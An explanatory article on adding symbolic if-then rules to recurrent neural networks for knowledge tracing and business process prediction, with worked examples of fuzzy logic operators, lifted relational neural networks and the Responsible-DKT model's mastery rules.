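# Adding symbolic rules to recurrent neural networks to make sequence predictions interpretable

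## Sequence predictors, symbolic rules and what counts as an explanation

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read in a vector of numbers called its hidden state. After training on many completed sequences, it can predict the next item of a new one, such as whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly or which step comes next in an approval process. These predictions are often good, but nobody can tell from the numbers in the hidden state why the network made a particular prediction, which is awkward for a teacher or caseworker who has to act on it.

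One proposed way to make a sequence predictor interpretable is to add symbolic rules, which are if-then statements about named conditions that a person can read. An example is "If a pupil gets three questions on a skill wrong, the pupil has not mastered the skill." People write the rules, and training sets the weight each rule gets. This work belongs to neural-symbolic computing, which combines logic with neural networks. Its proponents claim that the rules improve predictions and explain them, though both claims are open to dispute.

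### One pupil, fifty exercises

In *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, Piech, Spencer and colleagues (2015) plotted the record of a pupil who worked through 50 eighth-grade mathematics exercises on Khan Academy, an online learning site. She got two square-root problems right and then missed one on x-intercepts, the points where a line crosses the horizontal axis. The other 47 exercises were on x-intercepts, y-intercepts and graphing linear equations. After each answer, the model estimated the probability that she would get each type of exercise right if it came next. She seemed to master both kinds of intercept and then had trouble applying that knowledge to graphs.

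This task is called knowledge tracing. An interaction at step $t$ is a pair $x_t = (q_t, a_t)$, where $q_t$ identifies the exercise and $a_t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Given the interactions so far and the next exercise, the model predicts whether the pupil will answer it correctly. A tutoring program can use this prediction to skip what the pupil already knows or hold back what is still too hard. When the model is a recurrent network, the method is called deep knowledge tracing (DKT).

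### From answers to probabilities

A network computes with numbers, so each answer must first become a vector. The Khan Academy data has 69 types of exercise, and a pupil can answer each type right or wrong, which makes 138 possible events. The simplest encoding is a vector of 138 numbers, with a 1 in the position of the event that happened and 0 everywhere else.

Most later models use embeddings instead. An embedding is a learned vector that stands for a discrete item, stored in a table with one row per item. The rows start as random numbers and are adjusted in training along with the model's other weights, so nobody assigns a meaning to any column. Piech and colleagues found that predictions were worse when the exercise and the correctness of the answer had separate representations than when they had a joint one. In *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2026)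 returned to separate representations, with 16 numbers each for skill, quiz and correctness, partly to keep the effect of a right or wrong answer visible.

The recurrent network then combines each new vector with what it has carried forward. In the basic version the update is

$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hx}\,x_t + W_{hh}\,h_{t-1} + b_h)$$

where $h_t$ is the new hidden state, $h_{t-1}$ the old one, $W_{hx}$ and $W_{hh}$ are matrices of trainable weights, and $b_h$ is a constant offset. The function tanh squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. A second formula reads the prediction off the state:

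$$y_t = \sigma(W_{yh}\,h_t + b_y)$$

The expression in the brackets is the logit, an unbounded score. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns it into a probability. The output has one entry for each exercise type, and the prediction for the next exercise is the entry for its type.

In a toy example, the hidden state is a single number that starts at 0, and the input is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The input weight is 0.8, the recurrent weight is 0.5 and the offsets are 0. After the pupil's first right answer, the state is tanh(0.8) ≈ 0.664. After the second, it is tanh(0.8 + 0.5 × 0.664) ≈ 0.812. A wrong answer then lowers it to tanh(−0.8 + 0.5 × 0.812) ≈ −0.375. With a readout weight of 2, the predicted chance of a right answer falls from 0.84 before the mistake to 0.32 after it. This hidden state is easy to interpret because a high value means the pupil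 has been doing well lately. Piech and colleagues used a hidden state of 200 numbers, each of which feeds into all 200 at the next step.

Most of their successors, like their own best model, use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997. An LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state $C_t$, and a set of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step from the current input and the previous hidden state:

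$$C_t = f_t * C_{t-1} + i_t * \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t * \tanh(C_t)$$

Here $*$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication and $\tilde{C}_t$ is the candidate for new content. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each old value is kept, from almost none near 0 to almost all near 1. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much new content enters the cell state, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state. Information about an early answer can therefore last through many later steps, which is hard to achieve in the basic network because each update mixes the whole hidden state again.

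Training compares each predicted probability with the pupil's actual answer and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. It then computes the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

The usual score for knowledge tracing is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a public data set from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, Piech and colleagues reported 0.86 for deep knowledge tracing (DKT), against 0.69 for the best earlier result. The lead was smaller when Ding and Larson (2021) tested three versions of those data in *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*. On one version, DKT reached 0.82 and a regression on each pupil's past successes and failures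 reached 0.73. On another, the scores were 0.75 and 0.73.

### The same machinery for business processes

Predictive process monitoring applies sequence models to an organisation's event logs, which record the events in cases such as travel permits or requests for payment. Each event has a case number, an activity, a timestamp and often the person or department responsible. The events of one case, in order, form a trace, and the part that has already happened is a prefix. *Revisiting Predictive Process Monitoring in the Age of Foundation Models* (Fertig, Kirchdorfer and Sesterhenn, 2026) defines three common tasks on a prefix, which are predicting the next activity, the time until the next event and the time until the case ends. In suffix prediction, a harder variant, the model must produce the rest of the trace. It typically picks the most probable next activity, appends it to the prefix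 and repeats until it reaches an end marker.

The network differs from the previous one only in its input and output layers. An embedding table maps each activity to a vector, a linear layer maps numerical features such as elapsed time to a vector of the same length, and the model adds the two vectors. At the output, a softmax replaces the sigmoid and converts one logit per activity into probabilities that sum to 1.

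Recurrent networks are old but still competitive at predicting the next activity in an event log. Fertig and colleagues compared two models trained from scratch, an LSTM and a Transformer (the attention-based design behind language models), with fine-tuned language models and pretrained models for tabular data. On each of the five event logs, one of the two models trained from scratch predicted the next activity best. On a log of 13,087 cases, the LSTM was right 78% of the time and the language model Gemma 64%.

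*David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) included a baseline that counts which activity most often follows the current one and always predicts that. On most of the paper's seven logs, this baseline matched or approached language models with billions of parameters. A table of counts is about as readable as a model can be, so on such logs an opaque network is worth explaining only if it predicts better than the table.

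### Why the hidden state resists reading

Bayesian knowledge tracing was the standard method before DKT. It treats each skill as either mastered or not, and updates the probability of mastery after every answer. Its "guess" parameter is the chance of a right answer without mastery, and its "slip" parameter is the chance of a wrong answer despite mastery. Because these parameters have defined meanings, a teacher can dispute a slip rate of 30%, but has no comparable way to dispute a single number in DKT's hidden state.

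*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference using local and distributed representations. In a local representation, each number measures one identifiable thing, whereas in a distributed one the information lies in the pattern of numbers, so a single number means almost nothing on its own. Nothing in training makes the entries of a hidden state correspond to skills, since any arrangement that lowers the loss will do.

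Ding and Larson also tested whether the pattern as a whole tracks the pupil's skills, even if single entries do not. They simulated a pupil who answers 100 questions on one skill and gets all of them right, repeated this for three randomly chosen skills, and recorded all of the LSTM's internal values. These values differed at the start of the three runs but were nearly the same by the end. The two-dimensional plots they used to show this can mislead, but the distances between the full vectors also became extremely small. After 20 right answers in a row on any of the three skills, the model also predicted a better than even chance of a right answer on most other skills. Ding and Larson concluded that DKT comes closer to estimating general ability than to tracing separate skills.

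In another experiment, they left the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the last layer, which computes the prediction from the hidden state. This network scored 0.79 on the data set where the fully trained one scored 0.82, and 0.67 on the much larger EdNet data, where the fully trained one scored 0.70. Training the recurrent weights helped a little on every data set. But if random weights support predictions almost as good, accurate prediction is no evidence that the hidden state contains anything a teacher would recognise as knowledge.

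Piech and colleagues had been more hopeful, and proposed an influence score for pairs of exercises. The score is the model's probability of a right answer to exercise $j$ after a right answer to exercise $i$, divided by the sum of the probabilities for $j$ over all possible starting exercises. In their data, the scores recovered which topics were prerequisites for which. Karbasi, Saiedi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deep Knowledge Tracing Learn Semantic Relations Between Knowledge Components?*, applied the same score to three ASSISTments data sets and compared the resulting map of skills with one built from the wording of the questions. They tried nine ways of turning the wording into skill vectors, but the two maps agreed only weakly and inconsistently. Question text was available for at most about two thirds of the skills, and skills can be related in ways the wording does not show, such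 as their order in the curriculum. The relations inside DKT may well be real, then, even though they are not the ones a person would guess from reading the questions.

### Rules, and logic on numbers

Ciatto and colleagues count a notation as symbolic if its elements can combine without limit under a grammar and if every element and every permitted combination has a meaning. If-then rules qualify. A hidden state meets neither condition, because its length is fixed and its individual entries mean little. In process monitoring, the rules often concern order. For example, Mezini, Umili and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring*, use temporal logic, a language for rules about sequences, to express the rule that every occurrence of activity *a* must eventually be followed by activity *b*. Rule injection means putting such rules into a network's structure, its starting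 weights or its training objective.

The obstacle is that ordinary logic knows only true and false. A condition that jumps from 0 to 1 gives training nothing to work with, because the gradient is zero on either side of the jump. The common way round this is fuzzy logic, in which truth values are numbers anywhere between 0 and 1 and the connectives are formulas. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, examined a large collection of these formulas. One family, based on multiplication, looks like this:

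- $a$ AND $b$ = $a \cdot b$
- $a$ OR $b$ = $1-(1-a)(1-b)$
- IF $a$ THEN $c$ = $1-a+a \cdot c$

All three operations match ordinary logic when their inputs are 0 or 1, and their outputs vary smoothly for inputs in between. Suppose a model assigns a truth value of 0.9 to "this pupil has mastered x-intercepts" and 0.7 to "she has mastered y-intercepts". Then "she has mastered both" has a truth value of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and "she has mastered at least one" has a truth value of 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97. If the model assigns 0.4 to "she will get a graphing exercise right", the rule "if she has mastered both, she will get a graphing exercise right" has a truth value of 1 − 0.63 + 0.63 × 0.4 ≈ 0.62.

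Training can raise the rule's truth value in two ways. A small increase in the conclusion raises it by 0.63 times that increase, and a small decrease in the condition raises it by 0.60 times that decrease. The network can therefore learn to satisfy the rule by becoming less confident that the pupil has mastered intercepts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes an extreme case with handwritten digits. A network receives no labelled sixes, only the rule that an image which looks like a 9 when turned upside down is a 6. It can satisfy the rule perfectly by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, but it then learns nothing about sixes.

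The choice of formula matters as well. Three versions of AND are in common use, and they pass gradients on differently:

| Version of AND | Formula | Value at 0.9 and 0.7 | Value at 0.4 and 0.5 | Which inputs training can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $a \cdot b$ | 0.63 | 0.20 | Both, each in proportion to the other's value |
| Gödel | $\min(a, b)$ | 0.70 | 0.40 | Only the smaller |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0, a+b-1)$ | 0.60 | 0 | Both while the sum exceeds 1, otherwise neither |

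None of these operators behaves quite like the ordinary "and". Under the product version, joining a statement that has a truth value of 0.9 with itself gives 0.81, and joining ten conditions at 0.9 each gives about 0.35, so a long rule can count as mostly false even when every part of it is nearly true. Van Krieken and colleagues found many of the operators they examined, including some of the best known, highly unsuitable for training. The combinations that improved learning most in their experiments no longer obeyed the usual laws of logic. A rule may therefore work somewhat differently inside the network from the way a person would read it, which affects whether it can explain the network's predictions.

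The graphing rule, though it sounds sensible, was also wrong for the pupil on Khan Academy, who had trouble with graphs after she seemed to have mastered both intercepts. Most systems therefore attach a rule weight, a trainable number that scales how strongly the rule's conclusion moves the prediction, so that training can reduce the influence of a bad rule.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

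People who call such a model interpretable can mean different things. They may mean that someone can inspect its structure and find named parts. Bayesian knowledge tracing is interpretable in this sense, and so is a rule shown with its weight. The model's designer can usually settle whether a model qualifies by pointing to the named parts.

They may also mean that its explanations are faithful, which means that they describe what actually produced the prediction. Pointing to a rule in the network does not show this. For example, a network might contain the rule about three wrong answers and also a recurrent layer that receives the same three answers as input. The hidden state may lower the prediction on its own while the rule contributes almost nothing, and a diagram of the network would look the same in either case. Finding out requires an intervention, such as switching the rule off and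 checking whether the prediction changes. Faithfulness is just as much a concern for post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. SHAP and LIME, two popular tools of this kind, score how much each input contributed. Ciatto and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean that rules extracted from a network reproduce its outputs. This is a weaker property than faithfulness, because two models can give the same outputs on every test case but compute them differently.

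Interpretability may also mean that a person can use the explanation. Ciatto and colleagues tie it to the mental effort an observer needs, and regard a system as understandable when people can predict what it will do. Whether a model is interpretable then depends on the observer. A complete printout of an LSTM's arithmetic is faithful to the model but wouldn't help a teacher. "She got the last three wrong" would help, if true, though only a trial with teachers could show whether it leads them to better decisions. A good explanation may also lower a user's trust, as it should if the model relies on something silly.

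Researchers can easily demonstrate the first of these properties and then write as if the other two followed. The survey by Ciatto and colleagues is more careful about injection than many papers that use it. In their account, adding trusted rules *bypasses* the need for transparency because the rules constrain the network's behaviour and make it more predictable, even though the network remains opaque. This claim is about control, and it could hold even if the rules explain very little.

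How much the rules can explain also depends on where they are placed. Some researchers make each rule a weighted part of the network beside the recurrent layers, as Hooshyar and colleagues do in Responsible-DKT. Others write the rules into the recurrence itself, so that the hidden state starts out as the state of a small state machine whose transitions a person can follow. Rules can also be used only during training, as a penalty on predictions that break them, but then the finished network contains no explicit rule. Other researchers prefer to learn the rules from data and have a second network correct their errors. Defenders of purely data-driven networks would leave the rules out, accept whatever accuracy the data allow, and explain the predictions afterwards.

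## Rules as weighted parts of the network

Hooshyar, Šír and colleagues (2025), in *Towards responsible AI for education*, favour building explicit educational concepts and rules directly into the neural network that makes the predictions. These concepts and rules take a form compatible with the network's learned numbers, so the network can reason with them while it learns from data.

Hooshyar and colleagues made a fuller case a year later, when they introduced Responsible-DKT. They argued that a network trained only on answers has no way to include what teachers already know, such as which skills depend on which, and that it also learns accidental patterns in the data. They cite Cui and colleagues (2024), who found that knowledge-tracing models did much worse on data with balanced numbers of right and wrong answers, which suggests that the models had partly learned how often pupils succeed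 in general. The predictions can also move the wrong way, falling after a right answer or rising after a wrong one. Yeung and Yeung (2018) had addressed that problem by adding terms to the training loss that smooth the predictions, but this gives teachers nothing to inspect or correct.

A weighted rule makes the teacher's knowledge part of the network's calculation. When data are scarce, the rule supplies knowledge that the network would otherwise need many examples to learn. Unlike a SHAP score, an explanation that cites the rule refers to a real step in the computation, although that step may change the prediction very little.

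### Building a network from rules

Responsible-DKT is a lifted relational neural network (LRNN). Šourek, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2015), in *Lifted Relational Neural Networks*, introduced this kind of model for data such as molecules and friendships, where every example has its own size and shape. An LRNN is a list of if-then rules with a number attached to each. Two of their rules define parents:

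```
mother(C, M) ← parent(C, M) and female(M)     weight 1
father(C, F) ← parent(C, F) and male(F)       weight 2
```

The arrow means "if" and the capital letters are variables, so the first rule means that M is the mother of C if M is a parent of C and M is female. "Lifted" refers to the variables, which let one rule apply to everyone. The data are facts, which use names instead of variables. The facts here are that Alice is female, that she is Bob's parent and that she is Eve's parent.

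Grounding replaces a rule's variables with names in every way the facts allow. The first rule yields two copies, one for Alice as Bob's mother and one for Alice as Eve's mother. The second yields none, because the facts include no males. Each example's network includes only the copies whose conditions hold, so it omits rules that do not apply to that example.

The grounded rules then become a computation graph, in which each node applies a function to the numbers from the nodes below it and passes the result upwards. The designer chooses these functions. The table compares the functions used in *Stacked Structure Learning for Lifted Relational Neural Networks* (Šourek, Svatoš and colleagues, 2017) with the defaults given in *Understanding Rules*, a guide to PyNeuraLogic. Hooshyar and colleagues built their model in this Python library.

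| Part of the program | Node in the 2017 version | Default in PyNeuraLogic |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Outputs its given value | Outputs its given value, or 1 if it has none |
| One grounded copy of a rule | Approximates the Łukasiewicz AND of the conditions | Weighted sum of the conditions, passed through tanh |
| All copies of one rule with the same conclusion | Average, multiplied by the rule weight | Average |
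| A conclusion | Approximates the Łukasiewicz OR of everything that supports it | Weighted sum of everything that supports it |

The 2017 functions approximate fuzzy logic operators. For two conditions with values $a$ and $b$, the rule node outputs $\sigma(6(a+b-1.5))$. At 0.9 and 0.7 this gives 0.65, where the exact Łukasiewicz AND gives 0.60. At 0.4 and 0.5 it gives 0.03 instead of 0, and the curve still has a slight slope there, so training can adjust both inputs. Šourek and colleagues chose these settings partly so that a reader can interpret the network as a fuzzy logic program.

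By default, PyNeuraLogic uses a much looser "and". With weights of 1, two conditions with value 1 give tanh(2) ≈ 0.96, but one condition at 1 and the other at 0 still give tanh(1) ≈ 0.76. PyNeuraLogic applies the strict logic earlier, during grounding, when it creates the node only if the program contains or can derive every condition. The node then computes its value with ordinary neural-network arithmetic.

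Several rules may share a conclusion. In another example from 2015, three rules have high blood pressure as their conclusion, and their conditions are that a person is stressed (weight 1), is obese (weight 1) and exercises (weight −1). Alice is stressed and obese, while Bob is stressed and exercises. If each satisfied condition counts as 1 and there are no offsets, Alice's total is 2 and Bob's is 0, which a sigmoid turns into 0.88 and 0.50. Šourek and colleagues noted that rules with a common conclusion work like a logistic regression with the rules as inputs. The third rule makes no sense without its weight, because exercise counts against high blood pressure only because the weight is negative.

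Every example gets its own network, but all the networks share their weights, because a weight belongs to the rule and every grounded copy of the rule uses it. The set of weighted rules is therefore called a template. To train it, the program grounds all the examples and goes through their networks in random order. For each one it computes the loss, and then the gradient by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output through the graph. If a weight $w$ occurs in several places, its gradient is the sum of the gradients at those places, and the update is the usual one:

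$$w \leftarrow w - \gamma \sum_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial w^{(i)}}$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $w^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th occurrence of the weight. The next example's network starts from the updated value, so what the model learns about one molecule (or pupil) carries over to the others, even though their networks have different shapes.

KBANN, a system from 1990, already turned rules into a network, but its rules had no variables. With variables, a designer can write one rule that covers any pupil, quiz and time, and training estimates only one weight for it. The 2017 program searched for its own rules, so people do not have to write them. On 72 data sets of molecules, it did about as well as hand-written templates, though slightly worse than the largest templates.

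### A recurrent layer as a rule

In 2015, Šourek and colleagues allowed no relation to depend on itself, even by way of other rules. That excluded recurrent networks, because each hidden state depends on the one before. Sourek, Zelezny and Kuzelka (2020), in *Beyond Graph Neural Networks with Lifted Relational Neural Networks*, extended the method to vectors and matrices and wrote a basic recurrent layer as a single rule that refers to itself:

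```
h(Y) ← W_f : f(Y),  W_h : h(X),  next(X, Y)
```

In this rule, f(Y) is the input vector at step Y, h(X) is the hidden state at step X, and next(X, Y) is the fact that Y comes directly after X. The matrices W_f and W_h are the weights on the first two conditions. The rule can refer to itself without producing a loop during grounding, because the "next" facts only run forward in time.

For the toy network in the previous section, the facts would be the inputs +1, +1 and −1 and the order of the steps. Grounding produces three copies of the rule, each taking the previous copy's result as an input. A second rule supplies the starting state of 0. The three copies compute the same states as before, 0.664, 0.812 and −0.375. The recurrent weight of 0.5 occurs in every copy, so training sums its gradient over the three steps, as it ordinarily does for recurrent networks.

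Sourek and colleagues wrote in 2020 that LSTMs, gates and attention did not fit the framework naturally. PyNeuraLogic's *Module Zoo*, the library's catalogue of ready-made layers, now includes all of them, but they are harder to follow than basic layers. The gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, takes eight rules plus a ninth for its starting state, and several of the eight only compute intermediate products.

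The word "rule" therefore covers two very different things in these models. Some rules state conditions that a teacher can check, such as whether a pupil has just got three answers wrong. Others compute a vector, h(Y), that nobody can check for correctness. Writing the recurrent layer as a rule makes its connections explicit and lets other rules link to it, but the hidden state is still as hard to read as before.

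### The neural path of Responsible-DKT

Hooshyar and colleagues trained Responsible-DKT on sixth-grade mathematics exercises from Opiq, a digital learning platform in wide use in Estonian schools, and in their tests it predicted better than versions without the rules. Each answer becomes three facts, with a fourth to link it to the next answer. Suppose that a pupil's fifth answer is a wrong one on quiz 954, which tests adding and subtracting fractions (skill 3):

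```
skill_input(5, s3)
quiz_input(5, q954)
correct_input(5, wrong)
next(5, 6)
```

Opiq's records contain scores, and Hooshyar and colleagues labelled a score "wrong" if it was below 37, the cut-off for the lowest quarter. A rule about three wrong answers is therefore a rule about three scores in roughly the bottom quarter.

The embedding tables alone hold 17,168 trainable numbers, 16 for each of 13 skills, 1,058 quizzes and two outcomes. At each step, the model takes a weighted sum of the three embeddings that apply and passes it through a sigmoid. The result is the combined embedding, $z_t$, which represents a whole event, such as a pupil getting a particular quiz on a particular skill wrong. The combined embeddings go into the first of two basic recurrent layers, and that layer's hidden states go into the second.

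The model receives a pupil's whole history as one sample, along with a query for each step from the second onwards, such as whether the pupil gets quiz 613 right at step 6. The answer to that query is already among the facts, as correct_input(6, right) or correct_input(6, wrong). If it could reach the output, the network would simply copy it. A further rule prevents this by shifting the recurrent output one step later:

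```
final_nn(t) ← rnn_out(t−1), next(t−1, t)
```

The prediction for step 6 then has access only to recurrent output from step 5 or earlier.

The published equations may shift one step too far. In the equation for the recurrent layers, the hidden state at step $t$ already comes from the combined embedding at step $t-1$, so adding the time-shift rule would also hide the pupil's latest answer from the recurrent path. The paper's diagram of a single prediction has only one shift, so the equations may just be loosely written. But if the code follows them literally, the latest answer can affect the prediction only through the rules described below, and those rules would seem more valuable than they would beside an ordinary recurrent network.

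Finally, the model combines the shifted state with the embedding of the item it has to predict, so the same hidden state can produce different predictions for an easy quiz and a hard one.

### Two mastery rules and an average

Beside this neural path, the template has three more rules with the same conclusion, that the pupil answers item $x$ correctly at step $t$:

```
correct(t, x) ← mastered(x, t)
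correct(t, x) ← not_mastered(x, t)
correct(t, x) ← avg_embed(x, t)
```

The "mastered" rule applies after two consecutive correct answers on the same item, and the "not mastered" rule after three incorrect ones. Hooshyar and colleagues do not specify in that definition that the three must be consecutive, although elsewhere they describe both rules as based on consecutive responses. If earlier failures still count, both rules apply at once to a pupil who failed three times early on and has since got two right, and they pull the prediction in opposite directions.

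Like the rule about exercise and blood pressure, the second rule is odd when read literally, because it makes a correct answer follow from a lack of mastery. It has its intended meaning only if its weight is negative, but a learnable weight in PyNeuraLogic can take either sign. If training made this weight positive, the rule would raise the prediction after three failures, even though its text would be unchanged. A teacher therefore needs to see the weight as well as the wording to know what the model does with the rule.

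Hooshyar and colleagues cite earlier work that puts mastery of a typical skill at about seven practice opportunities. They chose lower thresholds because their pupils' histories are short and sparse. The threshold of three wrong answers is meant to prevent premature estimates of mastery, and the threshold of two right answers is meant to set the minimum for positive evidence.

How often the rules apply depends on whether the model makes predictions by skill or by quiz, since $x$ changes accordingly. A pupil who does badly on three different fractions quizzes triggers the "not mastered" rule for the skill, but not for any of the quizzes. The data contain about 1,650 answers per skill but only about 20 per quiz, spread over 167 pupils. In the experiments, the model made predictions by quiz, so the rules are narrower than the phrase "has not mastered the skill" suggests.

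The third rule averages the pupil's past on the item:

$$\text{avg\_embed}(t, x) = \text{the mean of } z_i \text{ over all earlier steps } i < t \text{ with } x_i = x$$

This average ignores order, so a success on the first day counts as much as one yesterday. But it keeps the item's history separate from everything else the pupil has done, which a recurrent state may not do, given Ding and Larson's results. The average could therefore help prediction, but it is the least readable of the three rules. A teacher can understand its condition (earlier attempts at this item), but its value is a vector of 16 learned numbers, much like a hidden state.

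Training adjusts the weights of the mastery rules but cannot change "three wrong answers" to "four". A designer who is unsure about the threshold could write separate rules for two, three and four wrong answers and let training weight each one. Šourek and colleagues used a similar method, called soft matching, in 2015. Their example was a rule that a person has flu if they belong to a group of four people who are all friends with one another and all have symptoms. Friendship could be mutual, one-sided or simply assumed, and each definition had its own weight, so the rule could still apply with less force to a group in which two people were not friends.

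Richer rules would fit into the same template. Hooshyar and colleagues suggest rules about the time since the last practice, about switches from right to wrong answers that may indicate guessing or forgetting, and about prerequisites. A prerequisite rule might look like this (the wording is invented):

```
correct(t, X) ← prerequisite(Y, X), mastered(Y, t)
```

One such rule, with a single weight, would cover every pair of skills on a curriculum map. That includes intercepts and graphs, where the rule would have failed for the Khan Academy pupil. An expert who doubted the rule for graphs could write a separate version for that skill with its own weight.

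### How the parts combine into one prediction

Hooshyar and colleagues draw the complete network for one small case, in which a pupil got quiz 954 right at the first step and the model must predict the result of the same quiz at the second. To keep the drawing legible, they reduced each embedding to one number, used a single recurrent layer and let the mastery rules apply after one answer. The facts about the first step produce a combined embedding. This goes to the recurrent layer, which combines it with the initial hidden state, and to the average, which so far includes only that embedding. The right answer also triggers the "mastered" rule. The recurrent layer, the average and the rule all feed into one output node, which combines them and applies a sigmoid. If the first answer had been wrong, the graph would have contained a "not mastered" node instead.

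Because PyNeuraLogic adds up rules with the same conclusion by default, the output can be written in simplified form as

$$p = \sigma(n + w_m m + w_u u)$$

where $n$ is the logit from the neural path and the average together, $m$ and $u$ are the activations of the "mastered" and "not mastered" rules, and $w_m$ and $w_u$ are their weights. A rule that does not apply has no node and adds nothing.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that the neural logit for the next quiz is 0.4. Without any rule, the predicted chance of a right answer is σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60. If the pupil has three wrong answers on the item and the "not mastered" rule contributes −1.2, the logit becomes −0.8 and the prediction falls to 0.31. If the pupil instead has two right answers in a row and the "mastered" rule contributes +0.8, the logit becomes 1.2 and the prediction rises to 0.77. The same contributions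 have smaller effects when the neural path is already confident:

| Neural logit | No rule applies | "Not mastered" (−1.2) | "Mastered" (+0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

In every row, a contribution of −1.2 multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 0.30, and one of +0.8 multiplies them by about 2.2, whatever the neural path has computed. The rule's contribution therefore has a clear meaning, unlike any entry of the hidden state.

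Hooshyar and colleagues say that the rules "modulate rather than override" the neural predictions, because each rule's contribution is added to the neural logit. After the same three failures, a pupil with a strong record therefore still gets a higher prediction than one with a weak record, whereas a strict rule that three failures mean a wrong answer would give both the same prediction. However, a rule's influence is limited only by the size of its weight, and nothing in the formula keeps that small. A contribution of −6 would lower the prediction for the confident pupil in the last row from 0.95 to 0.05, which most people would call overriding.

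### Learned and fixed weights

In the main experiments, the network learned the rule weights during training. Hooshyar and colleagues used the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, whose gradient with respect to the logit is $p - y$, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient for the "not mastered" weight is therefore $(p - y)u$. If the activation $u$ is 1 in the invented example, the weight is −1.2 and the prediction is 0.31. A wrong answer then gives a gradient of 0.31, which makes the weight slightly more negative, while a right answer gives −0.69, which raises the weight by more than twice as much. These changes cancel out on average if 31% of pupils in this position answer correctly. If half of them did, the weight would rise towards zero and the rule would lose influence.

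A learned weight measures what the rule adds to the rest of the model. If the recurrent layers already lower their own logit after three failures, the rule has less to correct, and its weight can end near zero even if repeated failure is a strong sign that a pupil is struggling.

The starting value may matter too. Hooshyar and colleagues trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.0001, which changes a weight by roughly that much per update. Going from 0 to −1.2 would take about 12,000 updates, even if every update changed the weight in the same direction. With 105 training pupils and one sample for each, a pass through the data has at most 105 updates, so the change would take at least 114 of the 300 passes they allowed, and training could stop much earlier. A weight that the designer started at −1.2 could therefore end up well away from one that started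 at 0.

A designer can also fix a rule's weight, which PyNeuraLogic supports with a single command. The rule then keeps that weight whatever the data. This suits a pedagogical principle that the school does not want a small or biased data set to weaken, but it also prevents training from reducing the influence of a bad rule.

Hooshyar and colleagues tested fixed weights on one pupil's ten attempts at fractions, with both rules set to apply after a single answer. When the pupil got the third item wrong, Responsible-DKT's prediction dropped sharply. The ordinary network's prediction fell less, then rose again despite further wrong answers. By the sixth item, which the pupil got right, the ordinary network's prediction had reached 0.87 and Responsible-DKT's 0.71. Hooshyar and colleagues attribute the sharp movements largely to the set-up. The demonstration shows that a rule can steer the prediction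 when someone sets its weight by hand, but not how much influence the same rule would gain through training.

Even a fixed weight does not guarantee the overall effect if the neural path trains at the same time. Suppose the designer fixes the "not mastered" contribution at −1.2, but the data support a drop of only 0.4. The recurrent layers receive most of the same answers, so they can learn to add 0.8 after three failures. The total effect is then −0.4, although the displayed weight is still −1.2. A school that needed a guarantee, such as never moving a pupil on after three failures, would have to apply the rule after the prediction, where the network could not offset it.

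## Rules written into the recurrent weights

The recurrent layers of Responsible-DKT run beside its rules, so the layers can learn to offset the rules. Other researchers remove this separate path by writing the rules into the recurrent weights. They start from a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it reads symbols and accepts or rejects the sequence. They then set the recurrent weights so that the hidden state tracks the automaton's state. Each entry of the hidden state has a meaning before training begins, such as "this request is still waiting for approval", and the network has no second summary of the past that people cannot read. The network can also make reasonable predictions before it has seen any data, because its weights already encode the rules.

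### Inserting, training and extracting

Towell and Shavlik's KBANN, from the early 1990s, inserts rules into a network, trains the network on data and then extracts revised rules from it, a pattern that later work followed. Each rule becomes a unit, and its conditions become the unit's inputs. A rule with two conditions might have a weight of 4 on each and an offset of −6. If both conditions hold, the unit outputs σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and if only one holds, it outputs σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. KBANN also adds spare units and weak links so that the network can learn what the rules leave out. In *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Educational Knowledge*, Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang (2024) applied the method to 427 players of a learning game and reached 84.7% accuracy on test data, against 83.5% for an ordinary network. The percentages suggest a test set of 85 players, in which case the difference would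 be one player.

That network had no memory. Giles and Omlin carried the same cycle over to recurrent networks in the 1990s, with the transitions of an automaton as the rules. They used second-order networks, which multiply the input by the previous hidden state instead of adding the two:

$$h_i^{(t+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, x_j^{(t)} h_k^{(t)} + b_i\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 for the symbol at step $t$ and 0 for every other symbol, so the network uses a separate matrix of recurrent weights for each symbol. If the automaton moves from state $k$ to state $i$ on symbol $j$, the designer sets $W_{ijk}$ to a large positive value.

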